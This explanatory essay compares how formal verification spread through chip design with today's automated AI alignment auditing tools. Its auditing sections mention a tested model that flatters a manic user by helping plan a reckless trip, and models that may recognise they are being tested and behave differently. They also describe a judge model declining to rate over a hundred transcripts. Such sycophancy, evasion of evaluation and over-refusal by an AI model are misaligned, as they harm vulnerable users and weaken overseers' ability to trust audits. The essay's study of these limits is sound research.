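# What the Adoption of Formal Verification in Chip Design Teaches About Automated AI Alignment Auditing

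## What do chip verification and alignment auditing each try to establish?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a design. Engineers describe a computer chip in code, write down precisely what the chip must always or never do, and have a tool try to prove that these requirements hold in every case their stated assumptions allow. Chip makers use formal verification alongside simulation to find faults before manufacture. Over about thirty years, its use has spread from a few specialists to ordinary engineers.

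Alignment auditing is a much younger practice than chip verification. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines it as investigating AI systems to uncover hidden or unintended behaviours. AI developers now use other AI models for much of this work, and starting an audit takes little expertise. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an open-source auditing tool, runs a full audit from a single command, typically in a few hours.

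Chip verification helps engineers decide whether a design is ready to manufacture, a decision chip makers call sign-off. Alignment auditing helps developers decide whether a model is ready for users. The two practices provide different kinds of evidence for these decisions.

### How engineers describe a chip and check it

A digital chip is a very large circuit that updates in steps, timed by a clock signal. At each tick of the clock, small memory elements called registers take new values that depend on their old values and on the chip's inputs. Engineers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, today mostly in a language called SystemVerilog, to specify how data moves between the registers on every tick. Synthesis software later turns this code into logic gates (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026).

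A software company can send out a correction after release, but a chip company usually has to manufacture the chip again. The factory prints the circuit through a set of masks, and Wong and colleagues put the price of one advanced set at tens of millions of dollars. Fabrication then takes three to four months. When engineers find a serious fault in the finished chip, the company revises the design and repeats the process, which the industry calls a re-spin. Nenni (2026), in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, adds that a re-spin delays the product by months and damages customers' confidence.

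Re-spins are nevertheless normal. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, 320 of them on custom-chip projects, and found that verification takes roughly half of project time. Only 5% of the custom-chip respondents reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version went into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens warns against any single explanation, since chips now contain more processors and more embedded software, and firmware, power and security problems contribute to re-spins along with logic errors.

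Most of the checking is simulation. Engineers run the design in software, feed it inputs and compare the outputs with what they expected. Often they only set rules for legal inputs, and the software generates millions of random inputs within those rules. Each run follows one path through the design. The number of possible states doubles with each bit of memory, so a block with 30 bits has more than a billion. Real blocks have far more than 30 bits, so simulation can test only a sample of their states. Engineers decide when they have tested enough partly by using coverage metrics, which measure how much of the design the tests have exercised.

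A formal verification tool tries to prove that no permitted sequence of inputs can violate a property, which is a statement about the design precise enough for the tool to check. *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design* (Singhal, 2025) lists the possible outcomes. The tool may prove the property, or it may return a counterexample, a tick-by-tick run of the design that ends in a violation and that an engineer can replay. It may also run out of time or memory and return an inconclusive result, sometimes with a bounded proof that no violation occurs within a certain number of ticks. Formal verification cannot cover a whole modern chip. According to Wong and colleagues, teams prove critical properties of selected blocks and use simulation for the rest, so even in chip design the final decision depends in good part on samples of the chip's possible behavior.

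### One handshake rule

One example of a property comes from the widely used standard for the AXI bus (Arm, 2004). A bus is a shared connection over which blocks inside a chip exchange data. The sending block raises a signal named "valid" when it has data to send, and the receiving block raises "ready" when it can accept data. The transfer happens on a tick when both signals are high. The property is that once the sender raises "valid", it must keep the signal raised until "ready" is also high. Otherwise, a receiver that waits for "valid" before raising "ready" could accept data that the sender had already withdrawn.

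Singhal writes the rule as a property in one line of SystemVerilog:

`(valid && !ready) |-> ##1 valid`

The part before the arrow describes a tick on which "valid" is high and "ready" is low. The part after it requires "valid" to still be high on the next tick. If "ready" is still low then, the same condition applies again, so a rule about two neighbouring ticks covers a wait of any length. In a counterexample, the sender is offering and the receiver is not ready on one tick, and the offer is gone on the next.

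Engineers also have to give the tool constraints, which are assumptions about the inputs the block will receive from the rest of the chip. Without them, the tool checks every possible input, including ones the rest of the chip never produces, and reports failures that could not happen in use. A constraint that rules out too much will hide real faults.

Dan Gisselquist describes such a case on his engineering blog ZipCPU (2018). He took a demonstration block that the chip company Xilinx supplied with its design software, connected it to a ready-made set of properties for a simplified AXI bus, and ran a formal tool. The properties included the handshake rule and a requirement that every accepted request receive one response. After he filled in some missing starting values, the tool returned a counterexample. Two write requests arrived close together while the other side was slow to accept responses.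 The block accepted the second request before delivering its response to the first, had nowhere to record that two responses were due, and never sent the second.

Gisselquist then added a constraint that the other side is always ready for a response, and that failure disappeared. A matching failure turned up in how the block handled read requests, and the same constraint removed it too. The tool then proved the block correct for all time, even though the faulty code was still there. Gisselquist added the constraint only to look for further problems, and advised against ever doing so in production. The actual repair was a small piece of logic that stops the block from accepting a request while an earlier response is still waiting.

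The constraint also affected the handshake rule, which applies only on ticks when "valid" is high and "ready" is low. If "ready" is always high, there are no such ticks, and the rule holds for responses whatever the block does, which engineers call a vacuous pass.

### What a proof leaves open

Every result of formal verification has the form "under constraints C, design D satisfies property P". The proof covers every case the constraints allow, which no amount of simulation can match. But C, D and P all come from people or from tools people wrote, and a mistake in any of them can leave the chip faulty even though the proof is valid.

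Engineers can check some constraints. If a constraint assumes something about a neighbouring block, a colleague can prove that assumption as a property of the neighbour. Singhal demonstrates this on a block that issues identification tags. The method requires the neighbour's design, so it can't check assumptions about the customer's circuit board or software.

Properties are harder to check because they have to be compared with an intention. A block that never raises "valid" satisfies the handshake rule but is useless, so Gisselquist asked the tool to produce at least one run in which a read succeeds and one in which a write succeeds. The one-line version of the rule also allows the data to change while the sender waits. Arm forbids this, so the engineer has to write a separate property for it.

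In the late 1980s, Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge carried out proofs about Viper, a microprocessor that the British Ministry of Defence had developed for safety-critical uses such as civil aviation. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn argues that one cannot apply logic to an intention, which is in the architect's head, or to a physical chip, which one can only observe and measure. A proof relates two written models, and nothing can guarantee that either model matches what it represents. Cohn had found errors in Viper's top-level specification. The specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the machine, so no proof against it could show that a reset works.

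The description of the design also contained an error. Cohn had to translate a diagram of Viper into logic, swapped two line names, and derived plausible results from the flawed version before noticing the mistake more or less by chance. Chip makers have since closed much of the gap between the description and the design. The formal tool now reads the same RTL that is used for manufacture, and another formal technique, equivalence checking, proves that the gates compute what the RTL specifies. The remaining gap is between the design and the physical device. *The Formal Specification and Partial Verification of VIPER*, a technical report on the same processor, points out that devices wear out and break down regardless of what has been proved about them.

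Cohn was most concerned about what happens to such results outside the laboratory, where advertisements omit the assumptions that a formal theorem states. Companies were already selling Viper as a verified chip, although the proof was unfinished at the level of detail that covers the processor's arithmetic. Cohn had worked out what each instruction does at that level, but had not completed the last step of comparing this with the top-level specification.

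### What an audit reports

The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, with the current emphasis on behaviour. It defines verification as any justification, qualitative or quantitative, that a system meets its specification. An audit can contribute to verification in this broad sense, which includes formal verification as the narrower, mathematical case.

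Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI. An audit with Petri begins with a seed instruction, a short text that describes a scenario or behaviour to explore. In a worked example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed calls for a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for reckless plans. An auditing agent, an AI model with tools, receives the seed and writes the user's messages. The target model, the one being tested, sees only the conversation, in which the user says they have been awake for two days and want to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. The auditing agent adapts to each reply and can return to an earlier point to try gentler wording. Another AI model, the judge, then reads the record of the audit, called the transcript, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each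 of a list of dimensions, with reasons. In the example, the target gets a 6 for unprompted sycophancy because it helped plan the trip after the auditing agent softened the wording.

Some audits publish an average of many such scores. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 leading models of the time. Mean scores for "misaligned behaviour", on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.44 for the worst performers. Other audits report the share of transcripts in which a behaviour appears. Both methods measure how much bad behaviour a particular judge found in the scenarios tried, and the results, too, depend on choices that people made.

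If a model misbehaves in one situation out of a hundred and an auditor draws 111 situations at random, the chance that none of them shows the fault is 0.99 to the power of 111, or about one in three. With the more than 170 seed scenarios in Petri's current library, the chance falls to a little under one in five. This calculation overstates what the audit establishes, because seeds aren't drawn at random from what users will do. People write them with particular worries in mind, which makes an audit better at finding those problems but gives no measure of anything else. Anthropic called its pilot "very provisional" and said it had too few scenarios to explore many edge cases.

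A reported rate also means little without the judge's name, because judges differ even in which transcripts they will rate. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models re-read the same 893 audit transcripts to rate the auditing agent's conduct rather than the target's. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly on weapons and hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. An average from Claude Opus 5 alone would have left out a seventh of the transcripts, many of them on the most serious subjects.

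Finally, a model may behave differently in an audit than in use. Results can depend on the instructions, tools and memory given to the model, and an audit may supply different ones. The model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, and Anthropic concedes that the researcher then no longer learns how it behaves in general. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety describes AI auditing as still immature and lists this recognition among the things that reduce trust in audit results.

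In both fields, finding a failure is more reliable evidence than finding none. A counterexample shows that the described design can fail, provided the constraints are realistic, and a transcript in which a model deceives its user is worth investigating whatever the average score. But a completed proof rules out every violation possible under the constraints C, whereas a clean audit shows only that a particular search, with a particular judge, found no problem, and does not rule out any violation.

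### The comparison

Auditing, then, works by sampling, which makes it closer to simulation than to formal verification. The history of formal verification is still relevant because it shows how a demanding method of assurance spread to people who could not have built it, what the toolmakers had to package first, and how users then interpreted a "proven" result or a coverage figure whose conditions they had not set. Auditing agents may be at the start of a similar process. Someone who runs the standard seeds with the standard judge has chosen neither, much as an engineer who uses a ready-made property set has not written the properties. The questions to test against the chip industry's record are whether auditing can spread in the same way and what its new users would fail to notice.

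This comparison does not assume that anyone can formally verify a large neural network. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks, for instance that slight changes to an image don't change the label the network gives it. They can't prove that a network does not deceive its user, because they have not defined this as a property that a tool could check.

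## How did formal verification spread from specialists to ordinary chip engineers?

Researchers worked out the main ideas behind automatic formal tools in the late 1970s and the 1980s, but for years few companies used such tools on real chips. An expensive arithmetic error then made chip makers willing to pay for proofs. The tools also became more powerful, and vendors learned to sell them to engineers who would never study the theory.

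### The Pentium division bug

In March 1993 Intel introduced the Pentium, a processor for personal computers, with a fault in its division circuit. In Singhal's example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382 to five decimal places, but the Pentium returned 1.33374. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault in June 1994, and that December Intel offered to replace the chips. (Singhal's slides misdate the recall to December 1995.) Intel took a charge of $475 million.

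Simulation is poorly suited to finding faults of this kind. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has more than 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and a fault may affect only a tiny share of them. In *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors*, a 2003 account of Intel's work, Schubert calls formal verification the only practical way to check arithmetic for every possible input.

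According to Singhal, the bug led Intel, some other chip companies and venture capitalists to invest in formal verification. Singhal lists eleven companies that sold formal tools in 1999, eight of them start-ups. Many of their products were built on programs from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. But the field already existed when Nicely found the bug in 1994. IBM's formal tool RuleBase dates from 1993.

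### Intel and IBM bring proofs into their projects

Intel applied formal verification to the Pentium Pro only retroactively. For the Pentium 4, which went to manufacture at the end of 1999, Intel made it part of verification from early in the project. The formal verification team concentrated on areas where bugs had previously reached finished chips, mainly floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding.

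Schubert reports that the team wrote some 14,000 specifications and, before the first chips arrived, found 18 critical bugs that might otherwise have gone undetected. One was a rounding error in multiplication that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts. By comparison, Intel recorded 7,855 logic bugs in the design before manufacture. Simulation and code inspection found most of those, and Intel used proof to find bugs those methods were likely to miss.

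These proofs took a great deal of expert labour because of how the tools worked. A model checker, the main type of formal tool, works out which states a design can reach. Singhal demonstrates this on a toy circuit with three bits of memory, which give it eight possible states. The tool begins with the starting state, adds every state the circuit can reach in one clock tick, and repeats this until it finds no new states. In the example it stops at five states. The property being checked forbids a state outside those five, so the tool has proved that the property holds.

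Intel's model checkers could prove a property directly only for pieces of logic with hundreds of inputs and memory elements. For anything larger, engineers had to split the property into simpler ones, prove each of them, and then prove every assumption they had made. They had to split a single property of the Pentium 4's scheduler into hundreds of simpler ones, and later changes to the design made the proof hard to maintain. A proof about the memory unit took about three years of one person's time.

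Better algorithms reduced this burden. In 1999 Armin Biere and three colleagues published a method called bounded model checking. The tool links copies of the circuit, one for each clock tick, and uses a solver to check whether any inputs can drive the chain into a forbidden state. Any such inputs are a counterexample, and if there are none, the result is a proof that covers only that number of ticks. Schubert reported that solvers of this type handled much larger pieces of logic, with less splitting by hand, or none. A different new method, together with work already done, cut the memory-unit proof to 5 person-quarters on a revised processor and 1.5 on the next.

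Intel also automated the re-running of finished proofs, because the design kept changing. When engineers re-ran the proofs on the first processor derived from the Pentium 4, they found another complex floating-point bug. Re-running a proof requires far less skill than constructing one, so this was an early push-button use of formal verification, although experts had written everything being run.

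IBM moved in the same direction over a longer period. Paruthi's *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* describes an experiment on the POWER3 processor in 1996 and a larger effort on POWER4. In both projects, engineers could check only small pieces of logic and had to write complicated assumptions about everything around each piece. Through POWER6, formal verification remained a side activity with its own plan, run by specialists.

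IBM then analysed the bugs from past projects and reorganised the work for POWER7, an eight-core server processor. The team verifying each unit of the chip now also owned the formal verification plan for that unit. Designers ran formal checks on their own code before handing it over, which avoided the slow cycle of submitting code, waiting for simulation to fail and submitting it again. Some designers built complete proof environments, while others inherited them from experts and maintained them. IBM also gave designers an equivalence checker for changes meant to affect only speed or power. Nobody had to write properties for these checks because the old design served as the specification. Formal verification found hundreds of bugs on POWER7. Experts still handled the blocks that IBM judged most complex or that had produced late bugs before.

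### A shared language for properties

IBM's reorganisation depended on a shared notation that both the simulator and the formal tool could read. Designers could write properties, called assertions, next to their own code, using either an in-house extension of their design language or the Property Specification Language (PSL), which IEEE made a standard. Intel's Pentium 4 team had written its specifications separately from the design, in a language called FSL.

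This let engineers reuse their work. They took assertions that designers had written for simulation and tried to prove them, with little extra effort. They also checked the constraints from their formal work as assertions in simulation. If an ordinary simulation run broke a constraint, the engineers learned that a proof had relied on a false assumption. This can catch mistakes like the constraint in the ZipCPU example, which assumed that the other side is always ready for a response.

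SystemVerilog Assertions, the notation used for the one-line handshake rule, later overtook PSL. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, a summary of a 2022 industry survey, reports 72% use for SystemVerilog Assertions and 9% for PSL. A standard notation saves engineers from learning a new language for each tool, but they still have to decide what the design should do and express it precisely. Pranav Ashar of the toolmaker Real Intent told Mutschler in *Formal Verification Comes Of Age* that this had historically been the difficulty.

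### Jasper and the turn to apps

Singhal and Joe Higgins founded the start-up Jasper in 1999. It had more than ten competitors, and for three years it failed to raise venture capital. The founders decided to compete on usability, with a graphical interface that Higgins wrote alone. Singhal recalls that in the early years they made sure no customer evaluated the tool on the performance of its proof engines.

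For many years Jasper also supplied a person to operate the tool. Singhal's slides summarise this as "sold bugs, not tool", meaning that customers paid for a list of faults in their designs. Other toolmakers needed experts on hand too. Harry Foster, an early developer of property checking at Hewlett-Packard who later became chief verification scientist at the toolmaker Mentor Graphics, told Mutschler, "You had to ship a Ph.D with the tool."

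After an in-house trial, Nvidia invested in Jasper in 2002 in return for six future licences. Singhal credits the investment with saving the company. Jasper raised $7.1 million in venture capital the following year and hired a chief executive from sales. It also hired Niklas Eén, known for the solver MiniSat, to rewrite its engines, and in 2004 it bought a Swedish company, Safelogic, partly for its PSL compiler. Cadence, a large vendor of chip-design software, bought Jasper in 2014 for $170 million and still sells a formal tool under that name. This is a founder's account of a company that succeeded, and it can't isolate the effect of usability because Jasper also had stronger engines and support for a standard language by the time of the sale.

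Meanwhile, the whole industry was looking for users beyond a handful of experts. Dan Benua of the toolmaker Synopsys told Mutschler that vendors had struggled with this for more than ten years before they all settled on formal apps. These are packaged checks that each handle one narrow task and generate their own properties. Oz Levia, then a vice president at Jasper, explained that a narrower question lets the vendor automate more of the work. Customers could start with one app, typically one that checks whether a chip's blocks are connected correctly, and add others later.

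Foster added that app users often do not know they are using a formal tool. This removes the fear of an unfamiliar technique, but it also leaves some users with no reason to ask which constraints a result depends on.

### Intel's graphics group trains its designers

Intel's graphics group set out to teach engineers to prove properties of their own designs, which apps did not do, and published its experience in 2017. *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, by KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, reports that Intel's experts were covering only a small part of the designs that suited formal verification. The paper identifies three obstacles. Designers were afraid of a technique they considered esoteric. Managers could not follow its progress, because a proof effort looked either unfinished or done, whereas simulation gave them pass rates to watch. And people who used formal verification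 struggled to show that it was worth the effort.

The group first surveyed users with different levels of experience, who asked for simpler set-up, help with writing properties, quick support and training. In response, the formal team used its knowledge of how the graphics group organised designs to build a graphical interface that automated most of the set-up. The interface included property templates for common modules such as arbiters, the circuits that decide which of several requesters goes next. About 85 engineers took part in a two-week training programme. Each part of the design had a local "champion" with extra training, who answered questions and passed the hardest ones to Intel's central formal team.

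Managers also changed the incentives by making designers responsible for finishing the formal work on their blocks and adding that work to the checklists for project deadlines. To make progress visible, engineers divided each task into stages. For one arbiter with four requesters, they first allowed only two requesters to be active, then three, then all four, and finally lifted the remaining restrictions. The early stages excluded some legal behaviour, so the last stage had to use only valid constraints.

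The engineers found 82 bugs in twelve weeks by the paper's main count (it also gives 84 and "85+"). They started late in the project, when a stable simulation environment was already running, so many of these were bugs that simulation had not yet found. One arbiter could leave a requester waiting indefinitely if its two output ports kept becoming free in turn. Another bug appeared only when a particular sequence of four inputs came after an internal counter had passed two billion.

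KiranKumar and colleagues estimate that formal verification returned 220 times as much as simulation for the resources spent. This estimate is weak evidence because they weighted the bugs by how long they expected simulation to take to find them, and they had run the programme themselves. The paper also has no comparison group and no count of the bugs that remained. The bugs they found are better evidence because each came with a counterexample that a designer could inspect.

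For most of the execution stage, the designers worked independently. The central team stepped in when a proof didn't finish, or when a design needed simplifying before the tool could handle it. The designers are therefore a precedent for alignment audits by non-experts who have support from a similar team.

Training alone achieved less in another Intel group, which worked on Optane memory products. *Maximizing Formal ROI through Accelerated IP Verification Sign-off* (Chen, Vallabhapurapu et al.) reports that most of the group's design and verification engineers had been trained, but adoption stayed low. A survey found that the main obstacle was a belief that formal tools could not handle large designs. For its next project, the group formed a dedicated formal team. Experienced members set the structure of each proof environment and mentored the newcomers, and the designers divided the chip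 into blocks small enough for newcomers to manage.

### How many projects use it

The best-known adoption figures come from a series of industry surveys. They show substantial growth, although the early and late figures measure different things.

| Survey year | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | "Formal verification", possibly including equivalence checking | 19% |
| 2010 | The same | 29% |
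| 2012 | Property checking or automatic apps, excluding equivalence checking | about 32% |
| 2022 | Property checking | 35% |
| 2022 | Automatic apps | 32% |

The first three rows come from Siemens' *Part 11*, a blog post on the 2012 survey, and the last two from SemiWiki. In the 1990s vendors had sold equivalence checkers as "formal verification", so some respondents in 2007 and 2010 may have answered yes because they used one. The question was reworded in 2012 to exclude these tools, and Siemens warns that the results cannot meaningfully be compared with the earlier ones. Mutschler nevertheless reports the change from 19% to 32% as a 68% rise in the adoption of property checking. The two 2022 shares cannot be added together, because many projects use both techniques.

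Estimates of growth after 2012 also vary. The *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (Foster, 2020) put it at 6.7% a year for property checking and 13.2% for apps. Two years later, Siemens' *Part 9*, a post on the 2022 survey, gave 4.2% and 6% a year since 2012. Changes in who responded may explain part of the difference. In 2020 the share of respondents from North America had fallen by 11 percentage points, and Foster warned that such shifts could bias the findings. Both sources still show growth. Property checking was also considerably more common on large designs, where teams have more money and mistakes cost more.

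The survey's sponsor, Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics), has a commercial interest in the result because it sells formal tools. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) explains that the company wrote the questions, paid Wilson Research Group to run the survey and analysed the answers. The company left its own customer list out of the sample to limit bias. But until 2022 it recruited from industry lists that included members of Verification Academy, a training site that Foster co-founded, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. People who join such a site may be more likely than other engineers to use advanced methods, which would raise the figures.

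In 2024 the survey began recruiting participants through a sample provider that screened them for relevant experience, so Siemens EDA advises against directly comparing the surveys up to 2022 with those of 2024 and 2026. In its summary of the 2024 results, Siemens reported growing adoption of formal techniques but gave no percentage, and its summary of the 2026 findings has no figure for formal adoption either. The latest usable numbers are therefore from 2022, when about a third of projects used property checking and about a third used apps. These numbers count projects, so a team that ran one app on one block counts as much as a team that proved an entire arithmetic unit correct.

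### Who does the hard proofs

Only part of this growth came from the move from craft to push-button tools. *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (Murphy, 2024) attributes about half of reported use to apps and the rest to property checking, in which engineers have to supply the properties and constraints themselves. Murphy wrote the article after talking to the head of Axiomise, which sells formal expertise, so the emphasis on specialists suits the company. But Benua, speaking from the toolmakers' side, also told Mutschler that the leading users all had dedicated teams of formal experts, that such people were hard to find, and that apps were not replacing them.

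Murphy uses deadlock, in which parts of a chip wait for each other forever, to show where packaging becomes difficult. Standard apps can check a single state machine for deadlock. A check for several interacting state machines is harder to package because the ways they can block each other depend on the design. A check for a whole on-chip network is harder still.

Singhal's lecture gives an example of what a specialist contributes. A block hands out identification tags from a list of 256, and the engineer wants to know what the surrounding logic does when the list is empty. The tool has to search 256 ticks deep to reach that state, and its running time grows steeply with depth. In Singhal's illustration, going from 36 ticks to 37 doubles the time from two hours to four. The specialist therefore replaces the block with a much simpler model that follows a single tag, such as number 79, and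 records only whether the block still holds it. The list can't be empty while the block holds that tag, but as soon as the tag is handed out, the model may report an empty list.

The simpler model allows everything the real block can do, along with some behaviour the real block can't produce. A property that holds for the model therefore holds for the real block, but a failure may be a false alarm, in which case the specialist has to refine the model. The specialist also has to prove that the real block obeys the rules built into the model. Choosing a model that is simple enough to search but accurate enough to avoid constant false alarms takes judgement about the particular design. For large blocks, Singhal adds, writing the reference model to check against can take as long as writing the design.

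Some companies buy this skill from outside. After leaving Jasper, Singhal founded Oski, a formal verification company that Nvidia later acquired. Axiomise has built some of its knowledge into an app that checks processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Its engineers used the app to find more than 70 deadlocks in a processor core that others had already verified. Murphy reports that most of Axiomise's clients still prefer to have the company do the whole job.

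## What does a push-button formal check do?

A formal app and a specialist's proof use the same kinds of search engine. They differ in how much a person must prepare before the search and how often it finishes without help. Both differences come from how the engines work.

### State explosion

The state of a circuit is the set of values in all its memory elements. Each added bit doubles the number of possible states, so ten bits allow 1,024 and 30 bits allow about a billion. Engineers call this growth state explosion. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) illustrates it with a counter. An n-bit counter needs a number of gates roughly proportional to n but has 2^n states. A short piece of RTL code can therefore describe more states than any computer could list.

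Real blocks are far larger than these examples. *End-to-End Formal using Abstractions to Maximize Coverage* (Aggarwal, Chu and colleagues, 2011) describes work on a block that rewrites data packets and has 1,048,481 one-bit memory elements. The number of its possible states has more than 315,000 digits.

The first model checkers listed reachable states one at a time, which, according to Biere and colleagues, limited them to designs with a few million states. Later model checkers stored whole sets of states as compact diagrams of logical functions. They handled 10^20 states and more, but on many designs the diagrams became too large for the computer's memory.

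### Bounded model checking, step by step

Bounded model checking avoids storing the set of reachable states. The tool fixes a number of ticks, k, and builds one logical formula describing a run of that length that breaks the property. The unknowns are the circuit's states s0 to sk, including the inputs at each tick:

`Start(s0) ∧ Step(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ Step(sk-1,sk) ∧ C(s0) ∧ … ∧ C(sk) ∧ (¬P(s0) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sk))`

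The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". "Start" requires the run to begin in a legal starting state. Each "Step" is a copy of the circuit's logic that links one tick to the next, so engineers call this unrolling the circuit k times. The constraints, C, must hold at every tick. The last part requires the property P to fail at some tick, so any solution to the formula is a counterexample.

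Biere and colleagues describe an example system in which two processes share a resource. Two bits describe its state: 00 means neither process is using the resource, 01 and 10 mean one of them is, and 11 means both are, which the property forbids. The system starts in 00. From there it can move to 01 or 10, and from either of those back to 00. They then add a fault that lets the system move from 10 to 11.

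With k = 1 the formula has no solution, because one step from 00 can't reach 11. With k = 2 there are three states of two bits each, so there are 64 ways to fill them in. Only the sequence 00, 10, 11 satisfies the formula, and it is the counterexample. If a constraint ruled out state 10, the formula would have no solution at any length, but the fault would still be in the design.

A real circuit has too many combinations for the tool to try them all, so it passes the formula to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The solver works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives where at least one must be true. It picks a value for one unknown and works out what follows. Suppose it sets x1 to true. The clause "x1 is false or x2 is true" then forces x2 to be true, but another clause, "x1 is false or x2 is false", now fails. The solver goes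 back and sets x1 to false. If 40 other unknowns are still unset, this contradiction rules out about a trillion combinations.

If the formula has no solution, the tool increases k and tries again. If it raises k one tick at a time, the first counterexample it finds will be a shortest one. The original 1999 paper, *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, presents this as an advantage because short counterexamples are easier to understand.

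When the method finds no bug within its bound, it proves nothing about longer runs. Biere and Kröning recall in *SAT Based Model Checking* that industry accepted the bound immediately, while academics had reservations about the method's incompleteness. Chip companies already used simulation, which doesn't prove the absence of faults either. A tool that found bugs quickly was useful to them even when it could not finish a proof.

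### Three outcomes, and how induction completes a proof

When a search finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the tool typically reports a depth N up to which it has ruled out any violation. Running time grows quickly as N rises. If it kept doubling with every tick, as in Singhal's illustration, a search that takes two hours for 36 ticks would take nearly six months for 47.

A bounded check is a full proof if the bound is large enough to cover every reachable state. Without the added fault, the system with two processes reaches all three of its states within one tick, so a check to depth 1 is a full proof. But a 32-bit counter that increases by one per tick needs more than four billion ticks to reach its last state. For most designs, even working out the required depth is hard.

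Induction offers a way around this. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) showed how to do inductive proofs with a SAT solver. The tool checks that the property holds for the first few states. It then checks that whenever the property holds for that many states in a row, it also holds in the next state. If both checks succeed, the property always holds.

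One example is a three-bit counter that counts from 0 to 4 and then returns to 0. From every value other than 4, its logic adds one. The property to prove is that the counter never reaches 7, so every other value is a good state. Induction over a single state fails because the induction step starts from any good state, including 6, which leads to 7 but which the real counter never reaches. Induction over three states succeeds because three good states before a 7 would have to be 4, 5 and 6, and the counter goes from 4 to 0. The real run begins with 0, 1 and 2, which are all good, so the counter never reaches 7.

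Some designs have unreachable good states that can repeat indefinitely before leading to a bad one, and induction would fail on these designs at every depth. Sheeran and colleagues therefore consider only sequences in which no state repeats. With that restriction, induction eventually determines whether the property holds for any finite circuit, although it may take too long to be practical.

Another approach is to prove a stronger statement. "The counter never exceeds 4" passes induction over a single state, and it implies that the counter never shows 7. Engineers often had to find such statements by hand. A newer algorithm, IC3, constructs them automatically by finding states that lead to a violation and proving that the circuit can't reach them. With these methods, a tool can often give a complete answer even if its user doesn't know how they work.

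### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking is the clearest push-button success in chip design. It checks a later version of a design against an earlier one, which serves as the specification. Engineers mostly use it to compare RTL code with the gates that synthesis software produced from it.

*Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* (Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, 2006) describes how the common form of the check works. The tool matches the inputs and memory elements of one version with those of the other. It then assumes that matched elements hold the same values and checks that both versions compute the same outputs and the same next values for the memory elements. For each comparison, it can build a small circuit, called a miter, whose output is 1 only when the two versions disagree. A SAT solver then looks for values that produce a 1. If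 one version computes "not (a and b)" and the other "(not a) or (not b)", no such values exist.

If the two versions start in the same state and every comparison succeeds, they agree on every later tick. This is induction over a single state, and the statement to prove comes from the matching. The tool never has to unroll the design, and it can split a whole chip into many separate comparisons. Baumgartner and colleagues at IBM called this kind of check by far the most widely used form of formal verification, and attributed its success to its ease of use and its ability to handle the largest designs.

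Intel had the same experience. *Formal Hardware Verification* (Seger, 2015) reports that the company ran 100% of a design through equivalence checking before manufacture, and that every design engineer could run the check. Seger's example design had 3.5 million lines of RTL code, and engineers changed 250,000 of them in one week. If every change had needed a specialist to run the check, checking could not have kept up. By contrast, Seger describes writing the first specifications and scripts for property checking at Intel as knowledge-intensive.

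Equivalence checking becomes harder when engineers move the registers. In retiming, for example, they might replace two registers in front of an AND gate with a single register behind it. The new register has no single partner in the old design, so one-to-one matching fails. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, explain that the tool can still prove the two versions equivalent if it finds the right relation between them. In this example, the relation is that the new register always equals the AND of the two old ones. When engineers combine retiming with other changes to the logic, finding such relations can be as hard as model checking in general.

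IBM's tool for these harder comparisons can therefore return an inconclusive result, which rules out a mismatch only for a stated number of ticks. Baumgartner and colleagues say such results are uncommon and that hand-tuning the search almost always resolves them. Their engineers also had to add constraints, for instance to switch off start-up and test logic that legitimately differs between the versions, so the check was not entirely push-button.

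Even a perfect equivalence check only compares two versions of a design. If the old version loses a response when two requests arrive close together, an equivalent new version will lose it too, and the check will pass.

### Three formal apps

#### Connectivity checking

A large chip contains thousands of blocks that engineers have to wire together correctly. Many connections depend on settings, since one physical pin may serve several blocks. A connectivity app reads a table of intended connections and turns each row into a property, for example that a certain pin carries the serial port's signal whenever a certain mode is on. *Connecting the Dots* recommends a spreadsheet for this table, partly because designers unfamiliar with assertions can read and approve it.

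The app can run on an entire chip despite state explosion because each connection depends on very little of the design. Semiconductor Engineering's *Connectivity Checking Is A Perfect Fit For Formal Verification* explains that the tool removes all unrelated logic before searching.

Oracle used this app on a project whose team had no notable experience with formal tools and had not planned to use them. Siemens' *Do Formal Apps Help D&V Engineers Cross the Chasm* (2015) reports that the app cut the time spent checking connections by 66%. The team then used a second app to check the chip's control registers, and later wrote its own properties. Siemens sells both apps and chose to publicise this case, so the case shows that beginners can succeed with them but not how often they do.

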